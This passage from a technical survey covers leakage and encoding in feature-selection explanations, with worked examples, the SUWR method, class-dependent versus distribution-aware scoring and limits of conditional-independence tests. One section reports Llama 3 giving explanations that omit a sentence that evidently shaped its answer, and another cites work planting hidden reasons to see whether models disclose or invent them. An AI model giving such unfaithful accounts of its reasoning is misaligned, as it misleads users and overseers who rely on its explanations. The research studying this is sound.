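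The table also suggests why the weight had to be so large. Dividing the penalty by 20 gives an ENCODE-METER estimate of 0.023 nats for the explanation that shows only the relevant animal. The exact value should be much higher. If the display shows a dog, the label is "dog" with certainty if that animal is the relevant one and with probability one half if it isn't. For an observer who always recognizes the animals, the mutual information is

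H(0.75) − ½ × 0 − ½ × H(0.5) = 0.216 nats.

A weight of 2 would have pushed this explanation below −0.693 if both terms were exact, but with the published estimates it takes a weight of at least 12. A large weight makes up for the underestimate here, but it also magnifies overestimates. An explanation that doesn't encode loses 0.4 nats if the second network mistakenly estimates a dependence of 0.02.

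Puli and colleagues then scored REAL-X, limiting it to a single patch. For every image in the dataset, it showed only the relevant animal. On a simulated version of the three-bit problem with two extra noise bits, REAL-X could show one bit, and its choice matched the switching explanation on at least 80% of inputs. Its STRIPE-X score was below −0.69 in both cases. Poor training can't explain the simulated result, because Puli and colleagues replaced the trained selector with a direct search for the subset with the best score. The result follows from what the objective rewards when only one feature can be selected.

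This result qualifies the claim by Ellinson and colleagues that REAL-X avoids information leakage. In their tests, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature every time, but it could select any number of features, with a penalty for each one. When a limit on the number of features leaves no room for the control-flow feature, training on random masks doesn't prevent REAL-X from omitting it.

### Llama 3 and the second sentence

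Puli and colleagues also tested explanations written by Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective describing the writer's day and one describing a film. A second sentence, the control-flow feature, either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words it based that answer on.

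On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 named the adjective that described the film but did not mention the second sentence. In one pair of reviews that differed only in that sentence, it named "hollow" for one and "resplendent" for the other, so the second sentence must have affected which adjective it chose.

The EVAL-X score was −0.497, which is better than guessing (−0.69) and would not have raised suspicion. ENCODE-METER was 0.114 nats, which with a weight of 20 lowered STRIPE-X to −2.78, far below the score for guessing. Any weight above 1.7 would have put STRIPE-X below that score, so this finding depends much less on the weight of 20 than the result for photographs does.

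The prompt may have encouraged the omission. It required Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at but also to select as few as possible, and these instructions conflict when three pieces of text matter. The experiment is evidence that such explanations can encode, but it covers only one prompt, one artificial kind of review and a model that is now old, so it provides little evidence of how often current models' explanations do. The scores also cover only the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections.

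### Choosing each feature from those already revealed

Encoding needs a selector that has access to features it doesn't show. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, take that access away. Their method, SUWR (short for "sequential unmasking without reversion"), builds up each explanation step by step:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Use the values revealed so far to compute a probability of stopping, and stop with that probability.
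3. Otherwise choose one or more new features, again using only the revealed values, and reveal them.
4. Go back to step 2. Once the process stops, predict the outcome from everything revealed.

Once the method reveals a feature, it can't hide it again. Every value that influenced the choice is therefore visible at the end, so the choice can't carry information about anything else. Joint training is also safe with such a selector because its fixed-subset and explanation conditionals are the same, so a predictor trained on its masks has no code to learn.

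In the three-bit problem, SUWR can reveal c first and then a or b, depending on the value of c. That gives the full-input score of −0.325 with two bits. If it may reveal only one bit, it has to choose that bit before it has any information. Its best score is then −0.611, which it gets by always revealing a, for instance, and it cannot match the switching explanation's −0.441.

Oosterhuis and colleagues acknowledge that this blind first step seems odd, but prove that it is unavoidable for one-feature explanations if every combination of feature values can occur. Their condition is stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition because it rules out any influence of hidden features on the choice, even features unrelated to the outcome.

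They also conjecture that, if every combination of values can occur, SUWR can reproduce every selection rule without leakage. The following rule for three fair bits is a counterexample. A dash stands for either value.

| Input | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|
| 0 1 – | First and second bits |
| – 0 1 | Second and third bits |
| 1 – 0 | First and third bits |
| 0 0 0 or 1 1 1 | All three bits |

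Each of the eight inputs falls in exactly one row, and the visible values always determine the row. The choice of which bits to show therefore reveals nothing about the hidden ones, so the rule has no leakage. But SUWR can't produce this rule, because it would have to reveal the same bit first for every input, and each of the three bits stays hidden in one of the first three rows. SUWR's own explanations are still guaranteed not to leak, though other leak-free explanations exist and some might be shorter.

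### What SUWR achieves in tests

To check existing methods for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a problem with ten fair bits, in which the outcome depends on the products of five pairs. The problem is small enough for a linear program to closely approximate the lowest error that a selector without leakage can achieve for a given average number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a neural network for tables that selects features as it predicts) all had lower errors, so all four must leak. Like the switching explanation, REAL-X leaks by using hidden values to decide what to show. SUWR's error came close to the limit but did not fall below it.

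SUWR selected the control-flow feature every time on the three eleven-feature datasets that have one. Its AUROC on new examples was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, compared with 0.748, 0.774 and 0.842 for REAL-X. A predictor that received exactly the relevant features reached 0.818, 0.823 and 0.902. Irrelevant features made up 20% of SUWR's selections on the first dataset, against about 10% for INVASE. But INVASE selected the control-flow feature for only 56% of the inputs in that dataset, so leakage partly explains why its explanations were shorter.

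Oosterhuis and colleagues think leakage also makes overfitting worse, because it gives the two networks more ways to fit the training data. That would explain why the leaking methods did so well on the ten-bit problem, where training covered every possible input, but less well on new examples.

SUWR also beat REAL-X on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. On the clothing pictures, SUWR did better with six patches of nine pixels each than fixed selection, which shows the same patches for every picture, did with ten. On the digits, SUWR's lead over fixed selection almost disappeared above thirty pixels.

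The guarantee requires SUWR to run its selector again at every step, which is slow for large inputs unless the selector reveals many features at a time. SUWR also produces its own predictions and explanations and can't judge those of another method, as EVAL-X and STRIPE-X can.

### Text excerpts and written reasons

Later work on text makes the same distinction between the two conditionals. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studies models in which a selector extracts part of a text and a predictor classifies the extract. It points out that earlier work treated the outcome's distribution given the extract as if it didn't depend on the selector. In one of its examples, the selector picked only a full stop from a positive beer review, and the predictor could learn to treat the full stop as a sign of approval.

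Liu and colleagues' main demonstration is less convincing. They trained a selector to pick 10% of each beer review without regard to the label, and then trained a predictor on the extracts. It got about 95% of the training reviews right, while a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right on the same extracts. They conclude that the new predictor had learned from trivial patterns. But it did much worse on reviews it had not trained on, so it may largely have memorized the training extracts. The other predictor could also have scored low because it had never been trained on fragments.

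Their remedy adds a second selector, the attacker, which searches each text for an extract that makes the predictor give the wrong answer. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability on those extracts. If the predictor had learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker could select one from a negative review, and the predictor would have to unlearn the association. Liu and colleagues report better results than recent methods of the same kind on six text datasets and two graph datasets. However, a mixed review contains real evidence for the opposite label, and training the predictor to ignore that evidence could move it away from F(y | x_S).

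Puli and colleagues name explanations that a model writes in its own words as a direction for future work. These are harder to test because a written reason is not a subset of the input, so there is no distribution of the outcome given a fixed subset to compare it with. A written reason can also state the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this second problem when it scores how useful one model's reasoning is to another. Its method searches the reasoning for the answer, and a second version of the score gives no credit if the part passed to the other model already contains it. This catches an answer stated openly, but not one conveyed by, say, the order of the arguments.

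*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests for hidden influences by planting them. The researchers insert into a model's reasoning a reason to leave something out, then ask the model to explain the omission. They sort the replies by whether the model discloses the planted reason, invents a different one or stays vague. They can recognize a concealed influence because they put it there, as with the second sentence in the Llama 3 test.

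## When a few features score higher than the whole input

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found explanations that scored higher than the full input on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. Their evaluator, like EVAL-X, was a network trained on random masks, and they used the log score. Hiding part of an input should not make its outcome easier to predict, and with the exact F(y | x_S), no explanation method that uses only the input could score higher than the full input on average.

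### Why a selection made from the input cannot beat it

Take one input x, for which the method selects S. The outcomes for this input follow F(y | x), so the expected score is Σ F(y | x) log F(y | x_S) with only S visible and Σ F(y | x) log F(y | x) with everything visible. The second minus the first is

Σ F(y | x) × log( F(y | x) / F(y | x_S) ) = KL( F(y | x) ‖ F(y | x_S) ) ≥ 0.

This holds for every input, so it also holds on average, even if S differs between inputs. Jethani and colleagues derive the same result (Lemma 2) from the fact that processing an input cannot add information about the outcome.

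The argument applies to any evaluator q that receives only the masked input, so even a very bad one can't, on average, score a partial input above the true full-input score. But on real data nobody knows the true score, so researchers use the evaluator's own score on full inputs, which is lower by the average KL divergence between F(y | x) and q(y | x). If a method uses only x and its expected score is 0.05 nats above the evaluator's full-input score, then the evaluator's full-input score must be at least 0.05 nats below the true one.

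An excess can also occur because the method used the outcome, or by chance. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1 nat across images, its average over 2,500 images has a standard error of 0.02 nats. Comparing many methods at many subset sizes makes a chance excess more likely.

### Explaining the class that occurred

Many explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and FastSHAP, rank the features separately for each class. Jethani and colleagues call these methods class-dependent. The user must choose which class to explain, and if they choose the true label, the selection depends on y as well as x, so the proof no longer applies.

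The three-bit problem shows how this leaks the label. Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so that y copies a with probability 0.9. SHAP-S, which is Kernel SHAP with a surrogate, divides the probability of the chosen class among the features. With exact conditionals, it gives these Shapley values:

| Feature | Explaining y = 1 | Explaining y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| b | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.2 |

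If y turns out to be 1, the top two features are a and c, which give that outcome a probability of 0.9. If y turns out to be 0, the top two are b and c, which give it 0.5, although the full input gives it only 0.1. The other inputs follow the same pattern, so the average score is

0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.5 = −0.164,

compared with −0.325 for the full input. SHAP-S does better because it hides the relevant bit exactly when that bit would have been misleading.

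Leakage can raise a score without lifting it above the full-input score. When SHAP-S can select only one feature, it scores −0.373, which is below the full-input score. But the best one-feature explanation chosen using only the input scores −0.441, so the label is still raising SHAP-S's score.

Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a patient whose chance of readmission is 55%. If an explanation omits the word "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain, the chance might appear to be 80%.

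Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one makes the selection depend only on the input, so the bound applies again. Individual explanations can still be overconfident even when the average score is below the bound. The paper's proof of this (Lemma 3) uses two yes-or-no features, x1, which is 1 in 80% of cases, and x2, a fair coin toss. The first of three classes is certain if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and has probability 0.5 otherwise. The explanation shows only x1 when x1 is 1, and only x2 when x1 is 0. If both are 0, the reader sees x2 = 0, which gives the first class a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The explanation overstates this class for half of all inputs, yet its average log score is −0.848, below the −0.624 of the full input.

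### One ranking for all classes

Jethani and colleagues propose two methods that avoid choosing a class. Both define the value of a subset as

v(S) = −KL( q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x_S) ),

where q is the evaluator, and divide this value among the features as Shapley values. A feature earns credit for moving the prediction closer to the full-input prediction, even if it lowers the probability of the leading class. SHAP-KL computes these values in the same way as Kernel SHAP, and FastSHAP-KL in the same way as FastSHAP. The paper calls such methods "distribution-aware" and counts REAL-X among them.

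For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the exact SHAP-KL values are 0.339 for a, 0.213 for c and −0.184 for b, whatever the value of y. SHAP-KL's two-feature explanations score −0.325, the same as the full input.

However, if SHAP-KL can select only one feature, it always selects the bit that y copies. This is the switching explanation, which omits c. SHAP-KL therefore prevents label leakage but not encoding.

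### Inclusion curves on medical data

To compare methods, Jethani and colleagues rank each test input's features and reveal the top n% to the evaluator. They plot an inclusion curve of the average log score at 13 values of n from 0 to 100. The area under the curve, iAUC, is the average score over all values of n, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Outcome | Test cases | Unit revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
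| PTB-XL heart recordings | Right bundle branch block, a conduction disorder | 2,163 | 0.08 seconds |
| EyePACS retinal photographs | Diabetic eye disease, five grades | 2,500 | 32 by 32 pixels |
| MIMIC-IV discharge summaries | Readmission within 30 days | 584 | One token |

Many of the seven class-dependent methods exceeded the full-input score on all three datasets when they explained the true label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly did not, though FastSHAP-KL slightly exceeded it on the retinal photographs, and so did SHAP-KL on the discharge summaries.

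Jethani and colleagues used these two exceptions to separate leakage from evaluator error. Neither method uses the label, so they took the two methods' excess as a measure of evaluator error. The class-dependent methods had a larger excess, so they attributed that excess mainly to leakage.

This is reasonable evidence, but the excess of a method that uses only x is only a lower bound on the evaluator's error on full inputs. The error could also help class-dependent methods more, because they select different subsets. A closer control would be to explain, for each input, a class sampled from the model's predicted probabilities. If the model were accurate, the selections would resemble those made with true labels, but they would carry no information about the outcome beyond the input. Any remaining expected excess would come from evaluator error.

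The paper also checks that the evaluator performs as well as the original model on full inputs. Their AUROCs were both 0.997 on the heart recordings, 0.951 and 0.947 on the retinal photographs, and 0.774 and 0.775 on the summaries. But errors in the probabilities affect the log score even when they don't change the AUROC.

The next table gives iAUC for six of the ten methods when the class-dependent ones explain the predicted class.

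| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |

Jethani and colleagues prove that, without access to the label, the ranking with the best possible iAUC is distribution-aware. But none of these methods optimizes iAUC directly, and no type of method scores best on every dataset. On the discharge summaries, the intervals for SHAP-KL, SHAP-S and LIME overlap, so their ranking there is uncertain.

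### A balanced test set for an unbalanced disease

Puli and colleagues cite the retinal result as an example of evaluator error, which they say can come from poor uncertainty estimates or reliance on shortcuts. Another possible cause is a difference in the mix of grades between the training and test sets. In the EyePACS collection, 73.5% of the photographs are normal and 2% show the most severe grade. Jethani and colleagues tested on equal numbers of each grade, but they don't describe balancing the training set in the same way.

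On the balanced test set, an evaluator with no input would score −2.49 if it assigned each grade its original frequency as a probability, and −1.61 if it assigned every grade a probability of 1/5. Five of the ten methods had an iAUC below −1.61, so their scores may partly reflect the change in class frequencies.

Such a change can make a few features score higher than the whole input even if the evaluator is exact for the training population. Suppose 10% of training cases but half of test cases have a disease, and a finding is present in 60% of people with the disease and 40% of people without it. In the training population, the probability of disease is 14.3% if the finding is present, 6.9% if it is absent and 10% if it is unknown. On the test set, always showing the finding scores −1.171, but showing it only when it is present scores −1.107. Hiding its absence helps because the evaluator's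 probability of disease is already far too low, and showing the absence would lower it further.

The correction multiplies each class's probability by its test frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the scores become −0.673 for always showing the finding and −0.683 for hiding its absence, so the excess disappears. Applying the same correction to the retinal evaluator would show how much of its excess came from the balanced test set.

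### How evaluator error moves a score

For a fixed subset, evaluator error can only lower the expected log score. When the subset depends on x, the outcomes behind a given display follow the explanation conditional instead. Write G for that distribution, F(y | x_S, e(x) = S). Replacing the exact F(y | x_S) with an evaluator q then changes the score by

E[ KL( G ‖ F(y | x_S) ) − KL( G ‖ q(y | x_S) ) ].

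An error raises the score if it moves the evaluator closer to G. This can happen only when the explanation method encodes. If it doesn't, G and F(y | x_S) are the same, so the first term is zero and errors can only lower the expected score.

Suppose an evaluator for the three-bit problem is overconfident. When it sees only one bit, it gives probability 0.9 to y equaling that bit, but the correct probability is 0.7.

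| What the explanation shows | Exact evaluator | Overconfident evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | −0.611 | −0.765 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | −0.441 | −0.325 |

The switching explanation now matches the true full-input score, so the guarantee that the best-scoring explanations don't encode no longer holds. If the evaluator also gives a probability of 0.8 on full inputs where the true value is 0.9, the full input scores only −0.362, which is lower than the switching explanation's score.

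Puli and colleagues give a more extreme example with four features. The outcome y is 1 exactly when x2 and x3, two fair coin tosses, differ, while x1 and x4 are noise. The evaluator is correct except that it assigns probability 1 to y = 1 when it receives only x1, and to y = 0 when it receives only x4. An explanation that shows x1 when y is 1 and x4 when y is 0 therefore gets a perfect score of zero. Choosing between them doesn't require access to the label, because x2 and x3 determine the outcome.

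### Checking the evaluator

An evaluator with these errors would do very badly on randomly masked test data, since half the examples that show only x1 have y = 0. Even if it gave probability 0.9 instead of 1, its score on x1 alone would be −1.204 instead of the correct −0.693. The two errors would then lower the average score by only 0.064 nats over all 16 subsets, but by 0.255 nats over the four one-feature subsets. Evaluations should therefore report held-out log scores by subset size, especially for short explanations, because coin-toss masks rarely select so few features.

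Puli and colleagues recommend using the held-out log score over random subsets to tune evaluators or combine several kinds. The evaluator with the higher expected score is closer to F(y | x_S) in average KL divergence. But nobody knows the maximum possible score on real data, so the comparison doesn't show how much error remains.

A calibration check can reveal some errors without a second evaluator. Among cases to which the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.7, about 70% should have the outcome. The masks must be independent of the inputs, for example the explanation method's own masks shuffled between inputs. Without shuffling, even an exact evaluator would look miscalibrated on the switching explanation, because the displayed bit matches y 90% of the time. Recalibrating on those cases would raise the evaluator's 0.7 to 0.9 and train it to use the explanation's code.

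Good calibration is not enough, either. An evaluator that outputs 0.5 for each single bit is perfectly calibrated in the three-bit problem but does not use the evidence in a and b. MCal's linear adjustment of the class scores could not recover that evidence.

Averaging the probabilities of several evaluators also helps on fixed subsets. The average prediction scores at least as well as the evaluators do on average, because the logarithm is concave. For example, if the true probability is 0.7 and two evaluators give 0.9 and 0.5, their expected log scores are −0.765 and −0.693, while their average prediction scores −0.611. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the evaluators share. Hsia and colleagues used four imitations of EVAL-X to find single tokens that pushed the real EVAL-X towards a chosen answer, which suggests that separately trained evaluators can share many weaknesses.

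More training data reduces errors caused by a small sample, but it does not correct a difference in class frequencies between training and test data. More test data reduces only the effect of chance.

### What a test for encoding has to assume

Testing for encoding directly might avoid these problems, but it would require a test of conditional independence, because encoding is defined as dependence between the outcome and the choice of S given x_S. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test can work without assumptions when the conditioning variable is continuous.

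A test's level is the highest rate of false alarms it allows when there is no dependence, and its power is the probability that it detects a dependence that exists. Their result is that if a test keeps false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution without conditional dependence, its power is at most 5% against any dependence, however large the sample. Such a test does no better than raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases.

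A continuous value can carry information in arbitrarily fine detail. Suppose an explanation shows a lab value, and among patients with nearly equal values, whether the method selected that lab test is related to the outcome. The method may be encoding. But the selection and the outcome could both depend on the value's twelfth decimal place, and then the exact value would explain the whole relationship. No two patients in the sample share the exact value, so we can't tell from the data whether the method is encoding.

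Shah and Peters note that the other two variables may be discrete, so the result applies when they are a diagnosis and a yes-or-no record of whether the method chose S. If x_S takes only a few values, as in the three-bit problem, one can run a separate test for each value. Pixels are also discrete, but ten pixels with 256 brightness levels each have more than 10^24 combinations, so separate tests are rarely practical for images.

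Many practical tests guarantee only that, for each distribution, the false-alarm rate will fall to the chosen level as the sample grows, with no limit on how large a sample that takes. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that even with this weak guarantee, no test can eventually detect every dependence. Such tests can still be useful, because she constructs one whose power approaches 1 for any dependence above a chosen strength.

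Sutherland also applies the result to feature selection. For continuous features and outcomes, no test with this weaker guarantee can reliably detect every case in which a fixed subset loses information about the outcome. Matching F(y | x_S) to F(y | x) is therefore difficult in the same way as searching for encoding.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several assumptions that make testing possible, including a known parametric model, a known or accurately estimated conditional distribution, and smoothness. Smoothness is often plausible, since a patient's risk is unlikely to depend on the twelfth decimal of a lab value. Knowing the distribution of the features would also be enough, because one could then calculate how likely the method is to choose S given x_S. The generative version of ENCODE-METER, the measure of encoding in STRIPE-X, works this way but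 has to estimate the distribution.

In practice, estimation error is probably a bigger problem than hidden fine detail. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) studies a widely used family of tests and finds that errors in the estimated conditional means play a key role in false alarms. Choosing a suitable way to compare values of the conditioning variable is necessary for good power, but it also tends to increase false alarms. Estimation error can also produce a positive ENCODE-METER reading, so a positive reading is evidence of encoding only to the extent that ENCODE-METER's two networks are accurate on the subsets in question.
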